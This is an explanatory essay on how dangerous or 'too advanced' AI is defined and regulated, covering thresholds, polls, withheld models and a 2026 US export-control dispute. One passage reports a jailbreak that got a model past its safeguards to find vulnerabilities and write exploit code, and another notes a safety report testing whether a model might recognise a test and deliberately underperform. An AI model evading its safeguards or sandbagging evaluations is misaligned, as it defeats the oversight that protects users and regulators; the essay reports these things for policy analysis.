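# What counts as AI that is "too advanced", and how definitions of dangerous capability shape regulation

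## Why "too advanced" has no agreed meaning

An AI model is a program that developers train by having a computer adjust its internal numbers, called weights, using large amounts of data until its output is good enough. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write, program and answer questions in almost any field. Those at or near the most capable available are called frontier models. For several years, governments, companies and researchers have tried to decide when a frontier model's abilities call for special treatment, such as a report to a regulator, tests, limits on who may use it, or a ban. In public debate, people reduce all this to saying that a model is "too advanced" or "too dangerous to release".

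The remark that a model is "too advanced" sometimes describes a real decision. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Third Way, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were giving their latest models only to selected organisations. The models were so effective at attacking and defending computer systems that the companies wanted defenders to repair weaknesses first. A company can restrict access on its own judgement, but a legislature that wants to require this has to specify which models it means, and "too advanced" does little to identify them.

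Whether a model is "too advanced" depends first on the skill in question, since a model may lead the world in mathematics and be mediocre at laboratory biology. It also depends on the comparison, which could be with last year's models, a human expert, or what a person could already do with a search engine. The user matters too, because a hospital's security team and an extortion gang can use the same skill for opposite ends. So do safeguards such as refusals, monitoring and limited access. Finally, the answer depends on the decision being made. Someone can think a model is advanced enough that its developer should notify the government, but nowhere near advanced enough to ban.

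### Ambiguity and vagueness

Some of this confusion is ambiguity and some is vagueness, and they need different remedies. A word is ambiguous when it has several meanings, and vague when it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry illustrates the difference with "child", which can mean anybody's offspring, of whatever age, or a young person. A speaker can clear up that ambiguity by saying which meaning was intended. But the second meaning is also vague, and a speaker cannot make it literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. An age limit of eighteen is a stipulation, a line someone has drawn for a purpose. It cannot be judged as true or false, but others can judge whether it is simple, useful and reasonably close to ordinary usage.

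Many disagreements over "too advanced" begin because people mean different things by it. One person means that a model knows too much virology, and another that it acts with too little supervision. A short explanation can clear up that ambiguity, but the term is still vague. Suppose everyone agrees that the topic is help with biological weapons. A model that gives no more help than a school textbook is surely not too advanced. If one model is not too advanced, then neither is a model that gives a tiny bit more help. Repeating that step enough times leads to the conclusion that no model is ever too advanced. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, or the paradox of the heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* entry makes the same argument about a tyre that loses one molecule of rubber at a time. It adds that once the law sets a minimum tread depth, virtually every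 tyre is either clearly bald or clearly not. The ordinary word "bald" is still vague, but drivers can use the legal limit instead.

Better testing methods would settle some borderline cases, but others would stay borderline whatever anyone found out. Researchers can test whether a model can guide a novice through a particular laboratory procedure, but somebody still has to decide whether that much guidance is too much.

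### Capability, hazard and risk

A capability is something a model can do. A hazard is a way in which that capability could hurt people. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, which is also how the EU's AI Act uses the word.

Suppose a model can give clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible virus, and its developer runs it on the company's own servers. The model refuses such requests, staff watch for users who try to get round the refusals, and the company can close an account or switch off the service. If those safeguards work, the model does little harm. Once the developer publishes the weights, making it an open-weight model, anyone can download it, train the refusals away and run it on an unmonitored private machine, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The capability and the hazard stay the same, but the risk may go from small to very large.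 Two people who disagree about whether this model is "too dangerous" may both be describing it accurately, because one is thinking of what it can do and the other of what is likely to happen.

### Why informed people still disagree

Clearer wording would not settle the argument, partly because there is no single scale of AI ability. Models are strong at some tasks and weak at others, so the ranking of two models depends on the task. Narrow systems can also be dangerous. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023), a review of the field's vocabulary for the legal research group LawAI, notes the argument that tools built only for biological design may already help people misuse biological agents. A law aimed at the most general systems would miss such tools.

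The set of frontier models also changes constantly, as Sexton stressed in May 2026 when listing seven models from seven developers. A model that drops off such a list because better ones appear can still do everything it could before.

How much harm a model can do also depends on what other people do. A model that finds software flaws is most useful to an attacker before defenders patch them, and much less useful afterward. The restricted releases of spring 2026 were meant to give defenders time to patch first. A model could therefore be too dangerous for general release at first and acceptable a few months later, even if the model itself has not changed.

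People who agree about every fact can also differ on how much harm to accept in return for the benefits, because that is a value judgement. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, expects any limit on risk to involve difficult discussions about trade-offs between values (*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

### Sixty-nine terms, 101 definitions

Specialists have not settled on a better term than "too advanced". Maas reviewed the literature as of 2023 and found 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, which fall into four groups according to what they focus on.

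| What the definition picks out | Examples | Difficulty for a lawmaker |
|---|---|---|
| The form of the system | Artificial general intelligence, superintelligence, foundation model | For the more futuristic terms, no agreed test of when a system qualifies |
| The route by which developers build it | Brain-like AI, frontier model (by computation used in training) | Dates if developers find another route |
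| Its effect on society | Transformative AI | Hard to confirm until the effect has happened |
| A critical capability | Rogue AI, frontier model (by dangerous capability) | Nobody can list every such capability in advance |

Some of the variation in definitions is harmless. Engineers want a definition that specifies what to build, social scientists want one that helps them study effects, and regulators want one that identifies whom to regulate, so the same definition need not serve all of them. Problems arise when one group uses a term that another group defined. Maas cites research which found that AI researchers tend to define AI by technical function, while policymakers tend to define it by resemblance to human performance, which may turn policymakers' attention towards future threats. Courts may also read a term differently from the experts who proposed it, because in many countries they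 give a statute's words their ordinary meaning.

"Frontier model" appears twice in the table because it had at least three rival definitions by 2023. The first uses the amount of computation spent on training, which is easy to count but may not correspond to the abilities that matter. The second compares each model with the best existing ones, so regulators must keep updating the threshold, and a dangerous model no longer qualifies as soon as better ones overtake it. The third uses particular dangerous capabilities. This definition can stay the same as models improve, but someone has to devise tests that detect the capabilities before release.

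Maas uses cases from older technologies to show the consequences of getting this wrong. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one that could perform 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so fast that officials had to change the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. In both cases lawmakers regulated a proxy, something easy to identify that stood in for what worried them, and over time the proxy matched that worry less well.

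The legal scholar Jonas Schuett, whom Maas follows here, says a good legal definition covers neither too much nor too little and is precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Others would add that a developer should be able to tell before release, and ideally before training, whether its model will meet the definition. These aims conflict, most obviously precision and flexibility.

### What a usable threshold needs

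The usual replacement for "too advanced" is a threshold, a stated point on some scale at which a duty, a review or a prohibition begins. A speed limit, for example, has a quantity (speed), a cut-off (say 70 miles per hour), someone who measures (the police, with a camera), a consequence (a fine), and a way to revise it (the authority that set the limit can change it). "Too advanced" specifies none of these, and each is harder to settle for AI than for driving. People disagree about which quantity to use, the company that built the model is often best placed to measure it, and revision matters more because AI changes faster than cars do.

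Lawyers call a speed limit a rule. Traffic law also contains standards, such as the ban on careless driving, because no single measurement could cover all the ways of driving badly. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines the choice between the two for frontier AI, and calls standards "principles". A rule might require developers to test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release. A standard might require only that frontier systems be safe and secure, and leave developers to work out how.

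With a rule, policymakers decide in advance what companies must do, so companies know where they stand and inspectors can check compliance cheaply. But policymakers have to know what good behaviour looks like before they write the rule, and it will often catch some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. Rules also date quickly where technology is new, and companies may tick boxes or exploit gaps; Schuett and colleagues point to Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal. A standard lasts longer and leaves firms, which usually know more than the regulator, to work out how to meet it. But it gives less certainty, costs more to enforce and leaves room for arbitrary decisions. It can also be unfair in a way familiar to legal philosophers. Where a vague law does not settle a case, the judge imposes an obligation that the losing side did not definitely have at the time. A developer under a bare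 ban on "too advanced" models could therefore learn only afterwards that it had broken the law.

Most real regulation lies between the two. Schuett and colleagues recommended starting near the standards end, with close oversight of developers and an urgent effort to build regulators' expertise, and adding rules as knowledge improves. They state that they are assuming, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They accept that someone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start. Their proposal also needs regulators who can scrutinize developers closely, since they assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest.

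### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Nearly all proposals for AI use one or more of three quantities.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Training compute is fairly easy to measure, and because more of it has tended to produce more capable models, it serves as a proxy for capability and, less directly, for risk. However, better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, and some very large models may have only benign abilities. The Frontier Model Forum therefore regards compute as at best a first filter for models that may deserve a closer look.

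A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. This is closer to the actual worry, and by early 2025 it had become the most common type of threshold in companies' own safety policies. But as the virus example above shows, capability alone leaves out who uses the model and under what conditions. Some writers use the term for a level of ability alone, while others also include the safeguards that would make that level acceptable. When no safeguard would be enough, the threshold is usually called a red line.

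A risk threshold limits the likelihood and size of the harm itself, for instance the chance per year of an accident that kills more than a given number of people. It comes closest to what the public cares about but is the hardest to apply. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail, but nobody has comparable records for frontier AI.

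### What experts thought in autumn 2024

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked specialists how such thresholds should work. The researchers came from the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. They invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Every question was optional, and between 112 and 161 people answered each one. An open consultation from late July to 1 October collected free-form answers from 45 participants.

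The results reflect what participants believed at the time, and opinions may have changed since. The researchers did not ask whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and they acknowledge that this may have made thresholds look desirable, although some participants still doubted that they were suitable.

Participants agreed most strongly on how thresholds should operate. They thought outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (an average of 1.56), thresholds should be updated periodically to keep up with the state of the art (1.47), and governments should be able to enforce them (1.46). They also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can affect the people who set thresholds (1.54), and firmly rejected letting AI companies set them alone (−1.43). They did not want governments to set them alone either (−0.42), and preferred panels that include companies,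 officials, academics and affected people (1.08).

Survey participants disagreed most about whether some thresholds should use training compute (average 0.28), though several other statements divided them almost as much, including one on whether capability thresholds should decide when to pause development. They agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). Participants from the private sector leaned slightly against using compute to choose models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79). There was a similar gap over separate thresholds for open-weight models (−0.42 against 0.52). Both questions concern who would face extra obligations, but the size of the gaps is uncertain because only about a fifth of the participants who named their sector worked in the private sector.

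Participants were much less sure about precision. On whether thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers, 32% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest such share for any statement. Participants thought that current tests made capability thresholds hard to apply (1.21) and that nobody yet knew which safeguards were adequate for each level of capability (1.13). When Schuett and colleagues asked whether risk estimates are too unreliable for a strict rule against releasing models over the limit, the average answer was 0.00.

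## What the public, companies, campaigners and critics mean by it

People who call AI "too advanced" are usually making one of several different claims, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others. Most poll respondents are judging how quickly things are changing. A company that withholds a model is predicting what would happen if it gave everyone access now. Campaigners tend to mean that the people who ought to be supervising AI can't keep up with it. Some critics think that focusing on a model's capabilities distracts from the factors that determine how much harm it does.

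### The public: AI is moving too fast

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 American adults. It found that 64% thought AI technology in the US was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said it was "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

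Respondents had to decide for themselves what "too fast" meant. A truck driver in rural Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night, with his own job gone. A science teacher in Utah was frustrated that the president would not regulate AI companies. The driver's worry would be just as reasonable if the software in those trucks could not answer chemistry questions or write code.

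Other pollsters have asked slightly different questions and got nearly the same answer. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held that view, while 19% were content with the pace, 2% wanted it to be faster and 16% were not sure. In a Fox News poll of registered voters, 6 in 10 said the *use* of AI was moving too quickly. A government would need different laws to slow the development of AI than to slow its use, but the similar results suggest that many people hear both questions as asking whether AI in general is moving too fast.

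Questions about extinction measure something different. For *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll asked people in September 2026, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, giving the widely reported total of 73%. But the question is about future systems and includes both "could" and "potentially", so somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand might sensibly answer "somewhat concerned".

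*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, in which 27% said that AI was *likely* to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The samples differ, but most of the gap between 73% and 27% is probably because people can worry about a possibility without expecting it.

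Writing for the website Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* to see how much wording matters, using only polls with randomly recruited samples. Wording considerably affected the size of each group. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. But more people were negative than positive in all five surveys, which makes public unease about AI one of the better-established facts in this area.

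It is much less clear that the unease tracks what AI can do. Pew's ratio of concerned to excited people has risen from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one. Models improved enormously over those years, though Pew also changed its introduction to the question. But according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with that worry has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives has barely moved, from 45% to 44%. Both groups were living alongside the same models, so something besides capability, most likely politics, must explain why only liberals became more worried.

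Poll respondents may not have frontier models in mind. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll described AI as technology that lets computers do work people usually do, such as writing, creating pictures and making decisions. That description would cover a lot of ordinary software. Just over half of the respondents then said they knew only some things or hardly anything about AI.

Many of the answers are about trust. In September, 74% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing harm (33%). Gallup (2026) likewise found that most Americans have little or no trust in how businesses use AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

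When a Quinnipiac University Poll offered four policies on the pace of AI development, 47% of respondents wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that the public would rather slow AI development than stop it. These questions described capability only as "powerful", without saying how powerful. A poll published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) was more specific, asking separately about "Expert-level" and "Superhuman" AI. Nearly three-quarters of adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe. These results deserve some caution because the institute, which chose the questions, campaigns for such restrictions, and because respondents had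 to imagine the systems they were judging.

In the public's sense, AI is "too advanced" if it changes jobs, information and security faster than people and governments can adapt. Quite modest AI could do that if companies adopted it suddenly, while a far more capable system might not if it spread over thirty years. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. That is strong support for having a threshold, but it doesn't help legislators decide where to set it.

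### Companies: not for everyone, and not yet

Developers have more specific reasons for holding a model back. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Google held back Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026.

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for holding back | Mass-produced fake news, impersonation, spam and abuse | Attackers could find and exploit software flaws | Safety concerns, with cyber defenders given a head start |
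| Evidence published | Sample texts and scores on language tests | Examples of flaws the model had found, and a long safety report | Benchmark scores at first, then a safety report in October |
| Who got access first | Anyone, but only to a much smaller version | Large technology firms and maintainers of important software | A small group of trusted cyber defenders |
| What happened later | Full release after nine months | No general release planned for this model; newer models followed | General release after 13 days |

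GPT-2 was a program that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and published samples, including a well-known, fluent news report about unicorns living in the Andes. The samples were impressive for the time, but they were weak evidence of danger. They showed that a machine could write plausible nonsense, but not that a shortage of writers had been holding propagandists back. OpenAI said it was not sure that withholding the full model was the right decision, and called the decision an experiment. In August two young researchers from Brown University built and released their own copy. By November OpenAI had published the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

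Anthropic offered much more evidence of what Mythos Preview could do. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic described a few flaws in detail but withheld most of them because nobody had fixed them yet. This was sensible, but it meant that outsiders had to take much of the claim on trust. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and to some forty others that build or maintain important software. It said it hoped to offer similarly capable models widely once it had better safeguards. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks, but by November a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, was on general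 release.

AFP and Google gave different but accurate descriptions of Google's decision to delay the general release of Gemini 4 Argon. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company was withholding its most powerful model from the public for now. Google's announcement on the same day, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), said the model was "rolling out soon". *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan would get access next, but that Google had not confirmed a date for general release. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that access would widen once Google was convinced that the model was sufficiently robust, so Google itself would decide whether that condition had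 been met. On 13 October, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as announced in a second post also called *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes testing by Google and by independent outsiders, and considers whether the model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. OpenAI published nothing comparable when it announced GPT-2. But Google announced the restriction on 30 September and the report is dated October, so outsiders could not yet use it to judge whether the restriction was needed.

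When a company calls a model too dangerous to release, it is claiming that general access now, with current safeguards, would do more harm than it is willing to accept, and that waiting will reduce the harm. The case for delay depends on both parts being true. OpenAI's delay of GPT-2's full release had little effect on anyone able to build a copy, and somebody had built one within six months. The case for waiting was stronger with Mythos Preview because defenders could use the time to patch. Argon's 13-day delay would not have allowed much repair work, so it may have had more to do with Google finishing its safeguards.

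Critics have said since GPT-2 that announcements like these are marketing. A company that calls its product too dangerous for ordinary customers is also telling investors and future customers that the product is extraordinarily good. The company chooses which evidence to publish, and hardly anyone else has the access needed to test the model. The model or something better then goes on sale, often quite soon. A company may also hope that frightening legislators will lead to rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

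Defenders of the companies reply that holding back a finished model is an expensive way to advertise, because it costs money and gives rivals time to catch up. They add that a developer has to decide before it knows whether anyone will misuse the model, so GPT-2's harmless record is better evidence of how the release turned out than of whether caution was reasonable beforehand. They can also cite the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, which found in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended practice network.

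Critics who dismiss warnings about dangerous models as marketing may well be right about motives in some cases, but a company can want publicity and still be telling the truth about the danger. Independent testing separates Mythos Preview from GPT-2 here, and it would be useful whatever the executives' motives.

### Campaigners: ahead of anyone's ability to supervise it

The best-known attempt to set a limit on AI by comparison with an existing system is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released about a week earlier. It also called on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. Thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

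The letter defined its limit only relative to GPT-4, the best public model of the day, and asked everyone to stay at or below that level. It did not specify a task that models must not be able to do or an amount of computation. This had advantages for a short pause. Everybody in the field knew GPT-4, and people could sign without agreeing on which danger worried them most. Some signatories feared disinformation and lost jobs, while others feared that humans would lose control of AI altogether.

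However, the letter's threshold of "more powerful than GPT-4" would have been hard to apply as a legal definition. The letter did not say how to measure power, and which of two models ranks higher depends on the task. A laboratory can only roughly predict how good a model will be before training it, so it might learn that it had broken the pause only after the fact. Training compute would have been the obvious substitute, but OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4. A permanent ban in those words would also now cover many systems that are better than the GPT-4 of March 2023 but that nobody regards as especially dangerous.

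The signatories could fairly answer that they had asked for a six-month pause and had never proposed a permanent ban. They argued that developers were making models more powerful faster than anyone was learning to understand or control them, and that developers should pause until safety work caught up. This argument doesn't require GPT-4 itself to be dangerous, only that one of the next few steps would be and that nobody could reliably say which. The laboratories did not pause. Ortutay and Sanders noted that by autumn 2026 some heads of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump resisted it for fear of losing ground to China.

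On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. The Future of Life Institute signed again, alongside groups with much broader interests, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. The signatories cited that summer's incidents involving AI agents and whistleblowers' accounts, and concluded that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

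They wanted government, rather than the companies, to set binding safety standards for advanced AI, but did not ask for a pause. They also asked for compulsory independent evaluations before a developer deploys a model inside or outside the company, and for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Covering internal use matters because a policy that applies only at public release would miss a model that causes trouble while its developer is still using it privately.

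The letter does not define "advanced AI", which is defensible given its purpose. A coalition this wide might never have agreed on a numerical threshold, and the government that wrote the standards would have to define their scope anyway. But the omission leaves the hardest part of the problem for someone else to solve. To these campaigners, a system is "too advanced" when its possible harms are too great for the voluntary oversight its developer accepts. This is true only if the harms are serious, the companies' own precautions are inadequate, and government can do better. A capability test mainly helps assess how serious the harms are. Evidence about missed incidents and broken commitments helps assess the companies' precautions, and whether government can do better depends on whether it can hire people who understand the systems.

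### Critics: the wrong thing to measure

Some people who want AI policy to change don't think it should centre on capability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate much of AI research. But they expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations adapt. A hospital has to rearrange its work, train staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes before a better diagnostic model changes much for patients. They therefore urge reform of institutions and regard resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence.

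Two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, had already applied this thinking to misuse in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), using the example of an email that tricks its reader into giving away a password. A model asked to write a persuasive message to a company's employees often cannot distinguish a marketing manager from a thief, because the text may be innocent and the harm may lie in a link that somebody adds later. An email filter is better placed to catch the scam. Making the model worse at writing persuasive emails would hurt honest users and do little to stop the thief, who could write the message without it.

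In their view, calling a model "too advanced" attributes to the model a danger that depends on its surroundings. They would spend less effort deciding which models to keep from the public and more on repairing software, reporting incidents and strengthening defences against attackers. This policy is better only if defences improve quickly enough and work even against people with very good models.

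That condition looks easier to meet for some harms than for others. Organisations adopt new tools slowly, which is reassuring if the fear is that AI will upend the economy overnight. It is much less reassuring if the fear is a small group of attackers, who can adopt a new tool the same day without a procurement process. Email filters already exist, but there is no equally cheap defence against a new virus. A reader could accept the whole argument about jobs and phishing and still want a capability threshold for biology. Equally, the campaign to repair software before releasing models like Mythos Preview was a resilience measure, even though it began with a judgement about capability.

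Developers of open-weight models fear that a law against "dangerous" or "too advanced" models will make it illegal to publish weights at all, whether or not its drafters meant that. Since nobody can recall published weights, a legal duty to monitor users or switch a model off could amount to a ban on publishing. This was a central complaint about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. Its sponsors amended the text to clarify that the duty covered only copies under the developer's control, but many open-weight developers were still uneasy because the bill could also hold them responsible for what others did with a model after modifying it. The governor later vetoed the bill.

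They would add that openness itself has safety benefits. Independent researchers can examine a published model without asking its maker's permission, and small firms, universities and poorer countries can use it without depending on a few American companies. If only those companies may hold the strongest models, they will have a great deal of power, and the theft of a single model could still undo the protection.

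They tend to prefer a test based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to assess this risk and found that much of the research on misuse had not made the comparison. An open-weight model is too advanced by this test only if publishing it would make some serious harm noticeably easier than it already was, after allowing for what defenders could do in response.

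Asking how much risk a model adds is much better than asking whether it is "powerful", but the answer depends heavily on the starting point. If each new open-weight model is compared only with the last one, each may add very little, yet the total after twenty releases could be large even though no single release added enough to justify stopping it, as in the paradox of the heap. A fixed starting point, such as what a novice could manage with no AI model at all, avoids this problem, but a developer may then face restrictions for publishing something that its competitors made freely available a year ago.

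## How the United States restricted models in 2026 without a published threshold

In June 2026 the US government restricted the newest models of two American companies. It had not published a threshold for how capable or how poorly protected a model had to be before officials would step in. President Trump had ordered work on a threshold ten days before the first restriction. Officials finished their rules in August and decided not to publish them.

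### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), followed Anthropic's announcement in April that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious software flaws. Most of the order concerns cyber defence, such as protecting government systems and coordinating repairs to vulnerable software, but its third section concerns AI models. In that section, the president gave three departments 60 days to build a classified "benchmarking process" to test what models can do in cyber operations. He also told them to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show their models to the government.

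The Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security together develop the tests and the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and Homeland Security acts through CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks. The director of the NSA makes the final determination after consulting CISA and White House advisers. The text doesn't make clear whether the director sets the threshold, decides whether a particular model has crossed it, or does both.

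The threshold covers only cyber capability, so a model that was excellent at virology and mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The cut-off is part of the classified process. Officially, the developer of a model that crosses it is only invited to give the government access, for up to 30 days. The order counts those days back from the date the developer plans to give the model to other "trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it, though press reports often describe the period as 30 days before release. A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR.

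The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use the section as a basis for requiring licences, but it doesn't forbid them from using powers they already have, and a later clause preserves whatever authority other laws give each department. Under another clause, the order creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue under the order.

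### Anthropic's models, 9 June to 1 July

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand and had approved its release (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

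At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that immediately imposes an export-licence requirement on one company, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls to limit access to an AI model.

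In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. That risk could be a reason to control almost any powerful technology. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

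The more specific trigger seems to have been a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, which Rozenshtein summarises, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. When it tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model could write the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths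 About AI Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, mentions a different explanation, the claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the department (S&P Global, 2026).

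If Anthropic's tests are right, this jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere, and the ban would have failed a test of marginal risk. Anthropic had an interest in that result, though anybody with access to the other models and the report could check it. Officials also reasonably worried about more than this one jailbreak. Fable 5 was as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic was unwilling to release widely, so only safeguards kept those abilities from the public. One flaw in the safeguards is some evidence that there are others. But the government had no published standard for how serious a flaw had to be to justify a ban.

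Even if the NSA's threshold had existed in June, it would not have settled the dispute, because it measures what a model can do and these two models could do the same things. The dispute was about whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough, which is a question about risk. Anthropic later proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily somebody could find them. By Anthropic's own account, the Amazon jailbreak would score close to zero on added capability.

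On 26 June Lutnick allowed a listed group of organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, which makes sense if officials cared mainly about who had access. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general release the next day.

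By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flagged more harmless requests from programmers. The company had also promised the government expanded early access to important new models, quick warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Commerce said it lifted the controls because of a new evaluation of "diversion risks", as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Outsiders can't tell how far those risks had to fall, or whether the classifier or the promises mattered more. Anthropic added that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which, if true, makes it even harder to say what was wrong with the old ones.

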